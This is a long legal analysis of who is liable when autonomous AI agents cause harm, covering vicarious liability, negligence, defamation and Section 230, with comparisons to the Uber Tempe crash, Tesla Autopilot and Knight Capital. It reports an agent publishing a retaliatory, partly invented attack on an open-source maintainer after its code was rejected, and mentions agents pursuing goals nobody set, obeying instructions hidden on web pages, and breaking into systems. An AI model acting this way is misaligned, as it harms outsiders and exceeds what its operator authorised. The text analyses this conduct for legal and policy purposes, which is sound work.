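Few AI liability cases have reached the courts, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, so lawyers have little precedent to rely on. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, has tried to set out how English law applies to AI harms that nobody intended. Its statement, which is 130 pages long according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, does not bind any court. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports its main conclusion, that existing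 principles of contract and tort will govern most cases.

### Employees, contractors and frolics

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the work. Someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. To tell employees from contractors, courts ask mainly who controls how the worker does the job. A delivery firm that sets its drivers' routes and hours will probably have to pay if one of them carelessly hits a cyclist. A homeowner who orders a new roof and leaves the method to the roofer usually won't have to pay if the roofer drops a tile on a neighbour.

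Employers aren't liable for everything their employees do, either. In the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian in a part of London where the master said the cart had no reason to be. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own".

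Strictly, none of this applies to software, because an AI agent is not a person in law. But English law may hold some operators liable through non-delegable duties, which an organisation still owes after giving the work to someone else. Mills & Reeve notes that the Taskforce's final statement discusses these duties. A clinic might remain liable to its patients for an agent's mistake under such a duty, but a food blogger owes none to the restaurants she reviews.

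American scholars have mostly argued by analogy instead, and the result depends on which kind of human worker they compare the agent to.

### If control creates liability, why control anything?

Yao compares most agents to independent contractors. A user who asks an agent to get a speaking slot at Davos sets the goal and leaves the method to the agent, so by this comparison the user is not vicariously liable for the method. The user is also not vicariously liable if the agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, which Yao calls a "computational frolic". In both cases Yao would turn to the company that built or deployed the agent without adequate limits.

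To tell a bad method from a new goal, Yao would have a court examine the particular step that did the harm and ask four questions of the log:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of the agent's declared subgoals or tool calls lead from that goal to the harmful step?
- Did the step fall within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

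A harmful step with no such chain behind it is a frolic.

These answers matter less than they seem to when the operator only watches. An operator who approves nothing beforehand has usually left the method to the agent, so she escapes vicarious liability whether the agent used a bad method or departed from its task altogether (a "frolic"). She is liable only for her own fault, such as knowingly granting too much autonomy or ignoring warning signs. Even then, Yao would not treat a general setting like "send replies autonomously" as permission to invent damaging claims about someone. Yao would still consider the design defective unless the system gave specific warnings, limited the permission or checked with the user again.

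An obvious objection is that operators could reduce their liability by controlling their agents less. Kolt quotes another legal scholar, Oliver, who warned that applying agency law in this way would create "dangerous perverse incentives". Copyright law already has a version of this problem, because it makes a person vicariously liable for someone else's copying only if they had the right and ability to supervise it. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks for a report on market trends and whose agent sends out further agents to copy protected material. They fear that she would escape liability because she could not supervise those agents. Her defence would be weaker if she had a live activity list and a stop button.

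American employment law is less lenient toward people who don't supervise, because the test is whether the employer had the *right* to control how the worker did the job. A restaurant owner who never enters the kitchen still employs the cook. MJ Rathbun's operator could rewrite the agent's instructions, take away its accounts or switch it off at any time. That looks much more like an employer's power than a homeowner's power over a roofer. A roofer also has a business, and often insurance, so the injured neighbour can sue the roofer instead of the homeowner. Yao's comparison works better for a customer who uses a company's agent and can't change how it works.

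Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Since software has no intentions, they would judge the people who use it by objective standards such as reasonable care. Operators couldn't excuse themselves by blaming the software, but this principle doesn't settle whether to compare the agent with an employee or an independent contractor. A blogger who replaces a staff writer with an agent would remain fully liable, while one who replaces a freelancer might have been less liable for the freelancer's work in the first place.

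Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that an AI agent cannot go on a frolic, meaning a departure from its work for its own purposes, because it exists only to carry out tasks. Under Lior's proposal, the agent's principal is whoever was best able to affect its actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. That will often be the developer early in a technology's life, and more often the operator later. If several people qualify, each would be liable for the whole loss, so the victim could collect from whichever of them can pay.

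Lior's view of frolics fits the attack on Shambaugh better than Yao's does. The agent's job was to get code accepted, and it argued in its post that Matplotlib should have judged the code on its merits. An employee who abused a customer to win a sale would probably still be acting in the course of employment. Yao describes the attack as shifting towards a frolic, though the second of Yao's four questions could support the opposite conclusion. But Lior goes too far in ruling out frolics. If a stranger hides instructions on a web page and an agent obeys them, the agent is serving the stranger's purpose, and the operator's delegation explains much less of what happened.

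Lior's test also has a milder form of the incentive problem, because actual supervision is one of the things that make someone a principal. Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm beforehand and who has the resources to put it right. An operator gains nothing under that test by ignoring her agent, since she could have prevented the harm whether or not she was looking. But the person best able to prevent the harm can be different from the one with the resources to put it right. MJ Rathbun's operator could have prevented the attack by changing one permission, while the companies that supplied the models presumably had far more money but only a partial view of the agent's work.

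Yao's approach has a practical advantage, because a developer who adds a confirmation step protects people from the agents of thousands of operators, including careless ones. It is less clear that courts would hold developers liable for leaving it out. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. And when Yao assigns fault to a "developer or deployer", the deployer may well be the operator. MJ Rathbun ran on free software that its operator had installed and configured, so Yao's allocation could place the fault on that person.

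Mukherjee and Chang recount how Roman law handled a similar problem. A slave could trade with a fund that his master had entrusted to him. The master owed the full amount on deals he had ordered, but on others he owed no more than the fund was worth. A modern equivalent might make operators fully liable for acts they ordered and liable up to an insured sum for the rest. Creating such a cap would probably take legislation.

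### The operator's own carelessness

A negligence claim concerns the operator's own conduct, so it does not depend on what kind of worker the agent resembles. The Restatement of Agency makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" a legal agent. Kolt proposes a comparable rule for AI agents. The food writer might have been careless in choosing an agent with a record of inventing facts, in letting it publish unasked, in not checking what it published, or in keeping it running after the first false review.

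The claimant must first show that the operator owed a duty of care. Under the passage of the Restatement of Torts that Ayres and Balkin quote, a person ordinarily owes one when their conduct creates a risk of *physical* harm. Agents that work online mostly cause financial or reputational harm, and courts are more reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. A stranger who loses a day's business because an agent sent out a wrong date may have no claim. Harm to reputation falls under defamation law, which has its own rules about fault.

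Causation is especially hard to prove in claims about poor watching, because the claimant generally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an operator who checked her agent every ten minutes prevented only 40% of harmful blog posts. On those figures, an operator's failure to check probably made no difference to any particular post. A claim about the operator's settings is easier to prove, because an agent without permission to publish could not have published. Poor watching is easier to establish as a cause when there was time to act, as with a scheduled payment.

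The harm must also have been foreseeable, but the law doesn't require anyone to foresee exactly how it will happen. This matters for AI, which many scholars think is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules, as *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) observes. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children could play with them, so the boy won.

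By the same reasoning, an operator whose agent writes about real people can be liable for a false post even if she could not have predicted a retaliatory essay about a rejected code change. She would have a stronger defence if an agent she allowed only to publish recipes broke into a hospital's computers, because a recipe blog does not normally risk that type of harm. That defence gets weaker as reports of agents breaking into real systems accumulate.

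Lior wants courts to describe the risk broadly, because companies and users already know that AI systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them. Otherwise every defendant could say that its failure was new. As with moral blame, the description can become too broad, and Lior even cites the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips destroys the world. But an operator would still be liable only if it had been careless. Yao accepts that broad foreseeability can establish a duty but objects that it doesn't help courts divide fault between an operator and a developer who both foresaw the same general risk. Kolt questions whether foreseeability should limit liability at all for systems this unpredictable.

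### Is it safer not to look?

Watching an agent rarely creates a legal duty by itself. The legal duty, like the moral one, comes mainly from having deployed the agent. The main exception is when the operator has promised to monitor it. A company that advertises round-the-clock human monitoring may owe a duty of care to customers who relied on it, even if the company had no obligation to offer monitoring.

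What watching does change is how much the operator knows, and the law uses that knowledge in inconsistent ways.

| Rule | Operator who watches | Operator who never looks |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent supervision | Has taken some care, though perhaps too little | Easier to call careless |
| Failure to stop a harm after learning of it | At risk from the moment she learns of it | At little risk until someone tells her |
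| Defaming a public figure, which requires knowing that the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true | At risk if she reads the post and doubts it | Hard to show that she knew or doubted anything |
| Vicarious liability in copyright | Her log and stop button suggest she could supervise | Can argue that she couldn't |
| Vicarious liability of an employer | The right to control is what counts | The same |

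An operator who cared only about lawsuits might therefore prefer not to watch her agent, at least if it wrote mainly about politicians. But the US Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can support a finding of reckless disregard, although merely failing to investigate is not enough. An operator who turned off alerts after several complaints would face more legal risk than one who had never set them up.

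A much older American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), concerns an absent watcher. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines holding a row of barges in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and one carrying flour drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help in time to keep it afloat. Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. He ruled only that someone should have been aboard "during the working hours of daylight", when the harbour was busy. By analogy, the food writer may not have to stay awake for her agent. But an agent can act at any hour, and if she can't watch it at 3:10 a.m., she could stop it publishing then.

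### What care costs when a post names someone

Hand explained his decision with a formula that American courts and scholars still use. A person is careless if they leave out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Few precautions prevent a harm entirely, so it makes sense to compare a precaution's burden with how much it reduces the expected loss. That loss includes what other people suffer, not just what the operator might have to pay.

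Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent publishes 500 posts a year, 40 of which name a real person. The operator takes five minutes to read a post properly, and her time is worth $30 an hour, so each reading costs $2.50. One in every 400 posts that name someone does $20,000 in damage, so the expected loss from the 40 posts is 40 × 1/400 × $20,000, or $2,000 a year. The other 460 posts add $200 to the expected annual loss, since a post can identify someone without naming them. The operator catches half of the harmful posts she reads.

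| Precaution | Burden per year | Expected loss prevented per year | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only posts that name someone | $100 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Approve every post | $1,250 | $1,100 | No |
| Watch the agent's activity for two hours a day | $21,900 | At most $2,200 | No |

Approving posts about named people is worth the cost even if the operator misses most of the harmful ones. The $100 cost would exceed the benefit only if she caught fewer than one harmful post in twenty. The testers Anthropic studied refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and if she caught harmful posts at that rate, she would prevent $272 of expected loss. The result depends more on how often the agent defames people. If only one post in 10,000 about a named person were defamatory, the expected loss would fall to $80 a year, and she would no longer have to read the posts under the formula.

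The example also shows why a court might blame an operator for her settings but not for failing to watch. Watching for two hours a day costs about ten times as much as all the harm it could prevent, while the approval setting takes under four hours a year. However, the setting relies on software to recognise posts about real people, and the software would miss some. Judges and juries also rarely have figures like these. Htin proposes that operators report serious failures and near misses to a central database, partly so that courts can estimate P from those reports rather than from hindsight.

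### A standard that people can meet

Htin uses the formula to argue that the law often requires human overseers to do the impossible. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot reasonably check its answer. The burden of checking then "approaches infinity", and either the formula no longer works or the doctor is not negligent under it. Yet a court that knows the outcome may still decide that the doctor should have caught the mistake. In Htin's view, a regulator who requires people to do something they cannot reliably do is effectively requiring them to breach their duty.

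Htin would therefore judge the organisation by whether it gave the overseer a job that a person can do. For high-stakes uses, this could mean having overseers record their own reasoning before they see the system's answer, showing them when the system is outside the conditions it was trained for, and training them on failures as well as normal operation. On this view, an organisation that skipped these steps to save money would be negligent. Htin also wants courts to presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes an unexplained harm, unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

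This is a strong argument for an employee who has to watch too many agents, but a much weaker one for someone who chose to run an agent she couldn't supervise. Negligence law generally holds people to the standard of a competent person even if they can't reach it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. An operator who can't watch all night can still give her agent fewer permissions. Human limits are a good reason not to demand constant attention from her, but they make it more important that she choose the settings carefully.

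### The attack on Shambaugh as defamation

A defamation claim requires a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, and much of the attack on Shambaugh may not qualify. US courts protect statements that nobody could prove true or false. "It's insecurity, plain and simple" is a guess about his motives, and readers could see what the guess was based on. The claim that he "hid comments from other bots" is factual, but a court might not find it very damaging even if it is false. Shambaugh also says that the post presented invented details as truth, but he would have to identify them to sue over them. The food writer's agent created a much clearer case by falsely accusing a man of forging a hygiene certificate.

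If Shambaugh could identify a false and damaging statement, he would next have to show that the operator published it. In American law, a person can publish by a careless act as well as a deliberate one. Ayres and Balkin would require people who use language models to take reasonable care in writing prompts and in deciding whether to publish the results. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* gives the example of a writer who asks an AI platform about a college football player and prints the answer without checking it, although it describes another player with the same name. MJ Rathbun's operator seems no more careful than that writer, who chose to print those particular words, because the operator had agreed in advance to publish whatever the agent wrote.

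Under English defamation law, an operator's liability depends on whether they took part in the publication or authorised it, and telling an agent to blog frequently could count as authorising its posts. 5RB's *Liability for AI Harms legal statement published* says the Taskforce's statement covers defamation. An English claimant doesn't generally have to prove carelessness but must show serious harm to reputation. Shambaugh could find such harm difficult to show, because he wrote that his quick public reply had worked "for now".

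In the United States, the fault Shambaugh must prove depends on whether he is a private person or a public figure. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Shambaugh is a volunteer on a widely used project, and a court would probably treat him as a private person. The operator could argue that he was a public figure within the debate about AI contributions, but the Supreme Court has held that defendants cannot make someone a public figure by defaming them.

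His best evidence of negligence is that the operator habitually replied "you respond, dont ask me" and did not review posts before they went up. The operator could answer that the personality file forbade the agent to be an asshole and that no agent was known to have done this before. The second answer is weak if the relevant risk is false statements about real people, because language models had been producing those for years.

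If Shambaugh were a public figure, he would probably lose on the original publication, because an operator who hadn't read the post could hardly have doubted its truth. Scholars have proposed ways around this problem. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with malice, and would instead ask whether the people who designed and used it behaved reasonably. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the AI a legal person. Neither proposal is law. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the developer of a chatbot that had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, partly because the host had not shown that the developer acted with negligence or reckless disregard. The journalist who received the chatbot's answer did not believe it and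 never published it, so an operator whose agent publishes by itself is in a different position.

Shambaugh would not have to prove that the operator was careless if a court applied vicarious liability, treating the agent like an employee. He would still need to show that the agent had the fault defamation requires, which is a problem because software has no state of mind. A court might ask whether a human blogger who wrote the same post would have been negligent. Shambaugh could also argue ratification if the operator had adopted the post after reading it.

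### Leaving the post up

His case is stronger from the moment the operator learned about the post. Under the Restatement of Torts, a person can be liable for intentionally and unreasonably failing to remove defamatory matter that they know is displayed on property they control. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), writing on the wall of a tavern's toilet said that a woman was unchaste and gave her telephone number. Her husband called the bartender and told him to remove it within half an hour. The bartender said he was busy and would remove it when he got around to it. It was still there that evening, and a California appeals court held that a jury could find that the tavern's owners had republished it.

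MJ Rathbun's operator had more control over the blog than the bartender had over the wall, and deleting a page takes less effort than scrubbing a wall. After the agent reported the complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left the post up. A court would have to extend a rule about physical property to a page on GitHub's servers, which seems a small step. It would also have to decide whether the operator had read the post or only heard that people disliked it, because the rule requires knowledge of the defamatory matter.

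This claim covers only the harm that the post did after the operator knew about it. Many later readers presumably found the post through what Shambaugh himself wrote about it, which included his side. His request that GitHub preserve the account also weakens any claim for the time after he made it. There may be no new harm to compensate in a claim for negligently keeping the agent running, because the agent apparently attacked nobody else during those six days.

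### Could platform immunity protect the operator?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It generally protects GitHub from liability for what its users post. It can also protect users, as in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), where the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who reposted another person's article. Frazier and Volokh (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how AI-generated libel challenges this framework.

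MJ Rathbun's operator would have difficulty arguing that the words came from a model company's software and that the operator merely provided a place to publish them. The Act defines the provider of information as any "person or entity" responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. The agent is probably neither. A model company is an entity, but it did not ask for a blog about open-source software. The operator did, and probably wrote some of the personality file, so the operator looks at least partly responsible for the content. If the agent is only a tool, the argument fails completely because the post is the operator's own.

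Courts have long held that Section 230 applies even after someone complains. If it covered operators, they could knowingly leave an agent's defamatory posts online without liability, and the rule from the tavern case would not help the victim. No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers operators, whether an operator publishes a post by granting standing permission, or whether failing to watch an agent is negligent.

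Shambaugh would also need to find the defendant. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that the law has always dealt with corporations and other non-human legal persons through human officeholders it can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable human behind it. Shambaugh found a few clues to who MJ Rathbun's operator was and where they lived, but he didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

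## How courts and regulators treated people supervising cars and trading systems

An operator who only watches an AI agent is in much the same position as the driver of a partly automated car or the staff of a firm whose software trades shares. In both fields the machine acts first, and a person is supposed to notice and stop its mistakes. Courts and regulators have dealt with cases in which nobody stopped the mistake.

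### Tempe: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign legal fault, had unusually complete data from the car and from a camera facing Vasquez. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

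| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, then holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
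| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph a moment later | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. It relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave her no signal when the delay began.

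The alert came too late for the car to stop, which took 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, enough for a real chance of avoiding the crash.

Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data show no such activity. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Neither explanation was tested at trial.

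The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Htin also describes this habit of disengaging from a machine that usually works. She had completed this test route 73 times with the car driving itself.

Uber had made that lapse more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

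Uber also knew that its drivers used their phones. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 doing so, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It had a camera pointed at every driver but rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

### Why only the driver faced charges

The prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to another county. That county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), replied without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She recommended having an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night" and returned the case to Maricopa County.

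Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The *Sentencing Order* (2023) of the Superior Court of Arizona, Maricopa County, put her on supervised probation for three years. At the hearing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame, because putting her in the car alone had made a crash "not a question of if but when", NHPR reports.

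Both could be right. Vasquez does not fit easily into the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had working controls, knew her job and could have done it. Arizona also forbids drivers to watch videos. But an employer that removes the second person and the automatic brake, knowing that people monitor machines badly, is responsible for more than trusting the wrong employee.

Uber settled privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state after eight days. But only the operator was held criminally responsible. Because she pleaded guilty, no appeal court considered how much attention the law can require of someone in her position.

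### A jury divides the fault for a Tesla crash

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury in Miami had to consider both the driver supervising the system and the company that made it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching. He dropped his phone and, according to Insurance Journal (2026), went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending to look for it. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

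In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla had argued that McGee was entirely at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere, while encouraging them to trust it too much. Their argument was about standing permission, because even if McGee made the last mistake, Tesla had decided where the system would run and what would happen when a driver stopped paying attention.

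Tesla's share of the fault accounts for less than a fifth of what it owes. The jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% of that is about $42.6 million. Reuters (2025) notes that McGee was not a defendant and won't pay his share under the verdict. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing its total to roughly $243 million.

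That total may still be reduced or overturned on appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. The case then went to a federal appeals court, where it was still pending in July 2026. That month the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry and that the punitive damages are excessive.

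One jury's percentages of fault also don't bind the next jury. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial, so nobody knows how juries would have decided them. Tesla turned down an offer to settle this case for $60 million. The verdict shows that a maker can't count on a jury to blame only the driver, even when the driver admits he was looking for his phone.

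### Britain's immunity for people who don't have to watch

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle responsibility before a crash. It calls the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, that person is not guilty of offences, such as dangerous driving, that arise from how the car drives. The company that obtained the authorisation is accountable to a regulator for the car's driving. The regulator can fine the company, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

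The immunity does not cover duties that are separate from the driving itself, such as making sure the car is insured. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over, they have a set period to do so. When that period ends, they are responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have taken control.

The immunity is also limited to criminal offences. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. So victims don't have to prove a defect in software that only the manufacturer understands.

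The 2024 Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. It authorises a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs monitoring doesn't qualify, so its driver is still legally the driver. The Act therefore removes responsibility only from people who don't have to monitor the car.

Under a similar rule for AI agents, a vendor would have to either sell an agent as safe to leave alone and take responsibility for what it does, or tell customers to supervise it and leave them with some of the responsibility. It could not advertise the agent as able to work unattended and then rely on a clause in its terms of service telling customers to review every action. The British approach is still untested, and under a timetable the government announced in June 2025, the Act will not be fully in force until the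 second half of 2027.

### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

In share trading, regulators have put more of the responsibility on firms. Knight Capital was a US brokerage involved in about a tenth of trading in shares listed on American exchanges. On 1 August 2012, its software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out the causes in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

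In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Knight had also moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing Power Peg again. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept trading long after it had filled them, making over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

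Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at 8:01, its systems sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the staff who got them generally didn't read such messages as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault.

Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in one account. Their main tool for monitoring risk was a screen of completed trades. It sent no alerts, did not display the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading. At one point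 they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

A watcher has to notice a problem, identify it and stop it. Knight's staff noticed that something was wrong, but they could not tell what and did not stop it. They did not need to understand the fault to stop the system. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

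### What the regulator expected of the firm

The SEC found that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires these brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that are clearly mistaken or that would put the broker over a preset financial limit. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

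Knight's screen could not satisfy this rule, however closely someone watched it, because it could not stop an order from going out. The SEC criticised Knight for relying on tools like that. People at a brokerage may watch orders, but an automated control must be able to block an order before it goes out. This is about as close as a regulator has come to rejecting oversight by watching alone for a whole class of automated decisions.

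The order names only the firm, although it describes mistakes by several employees. It dates the violation from July 2011, more than a year before the loss. Unlike negligence, this breach didn't require harm, so Knight was breaking the rule even while its software worked. But a firm with well-designed controls could suffer a freak loss without breaking the rule.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3% of what Knight had already lost. Knight's trades had also moved the prices of dozens of stocks, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

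### Five seconds to raise the alarm in Europe

European Union Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to monitor that trading in real time whenever it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and staff in a risk control function independent of that trader must do the monitoring. The firm's systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it.

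A firm must also have a kill function that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, but this function cannot reverse completed trades. At Knight's average rate, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in the five seconds allowed for an alert to appear, and more while somebody read it.

For that reason the regulation doesn't depend on the monitors alone. Firms must set automatic limits on the price, value and number of orders, and on how many times a strategy can run. Once a strategy reaches its run limit, the system shuts it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, so a strategy that staff were only watching now needs their approval to continue.

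The EU rules would have addressed most of what went wrong at Knight after the market opened. But they can't guarantee that the person monitoring will understand an alert, and they do little for a firm that sets its limits too high.

### What transfers to AI agents

The cases and rules differ in where they put responsibility, partly because they look at different moments.

| Case or rule | The person watching | The company | What mattered most |
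|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Convicted of endangerment | No criminal charge | What the driver did in the last seconds |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | 67% of the fault | 33% of the fault and punitive damages, with an appeal pending | The driver's inattention and the design that allowed it |
| UK Act of 2024 | Immune from driving offences while an authorised system drives | Answers to the regulator for the driving | Whether the car needs anyone to watch it |
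| Knight Capital | The order names no individual | Paid $12 million | Whether the firm's controls could block an order |
| EU trading rules | The trader in charge and an independent function must monitor | Must provide alerts, limits and a kill function | What the firm had in place before anything went wrong |

Investigators tend to find a distracted person if they start with the last few seconds before an incident, and a company that removed a safeguard or never built one if they start with events months earlier. In the case of the food writer's false review, they would likewise find either that she was asleep or that the developer let her leave the approval setting off.

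The lesson about short intervention windows applies best to AI agents. A person has no more useful time to stop an agent from sending an email than people had to stop Power Peg, and an alert that arrives after the email is sent comes too late to help, as the one in Tempe did. When the window is that short, the trading rules suggest that operators should rely on limits that software enforces, and have people set the limits and decide when to restart. These limits work well for things that can be counted, such as money spent, messages sent or files deleted. A cap on posts per day would have slowed MJ Rathbun, but no numerical limit separates fair criticism of Shambaugh from defamation.

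People supervising agents also often have more time to act than people supervising cars. Vasquez had seconds, while MJ Rathbun's operator had 51 hours after the attack. When harm is that slow, an operator has less excuse than a distracted driver, and a court could reasonably expect more of the operator.

It is much less clear whether anyone has the job of watching an AI agent than a car or a trading algorithm. Whoever sits in a car's driving seat has a driver's duties under laws much older than Autopilot, and the EU requires trading firms to put a particular trader in charge of each algorithm. If six employees of a small company all use the same agent, no comparable rule determines which of them should be watching it. The company can fix this by naming someone, but it should also give that person the time and authority to stop the agent, because otherwise it has only decided in advance whom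 to blame.

Licensing is the hardest of these approaches to apply to AI agents. Drivers need a licence, and in the United States the people mainly responsible for designing a share-trading algorithm must pass an exam and register with FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. Arizona could take Uber's cars off its roads because it controlled the roads. But the AI agent MJ Rathbun ran on free software, and its operator needed no permission to start it and did not give a name.

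The 2018 Act can require insurers to pay victims first because British motorists have to insure their cars. Most people who run agents don't have to carry insurance, so a law that moved responsibility from the operator to the developer might leave a victim with a claim against a company that gives its software away and has no money. Knight had a strong reason to prevent another failure because it lost mostly its own money, but an operator may lose nothing when an agent defames a stranger.

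## Statutory oversight duties and the developer's share of liability

Drivers and trading firms had legal duties to supervise their machines long before AI agents existed. The European Union's AI Act will impose comparable duties on some people who run agents, although most of the agents described so far fall outside the Act. It divides duties between a *provider* (roughly the developer), the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* (roughly the operator), who uses the system professionally.

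### What the EU AI Act asks of each

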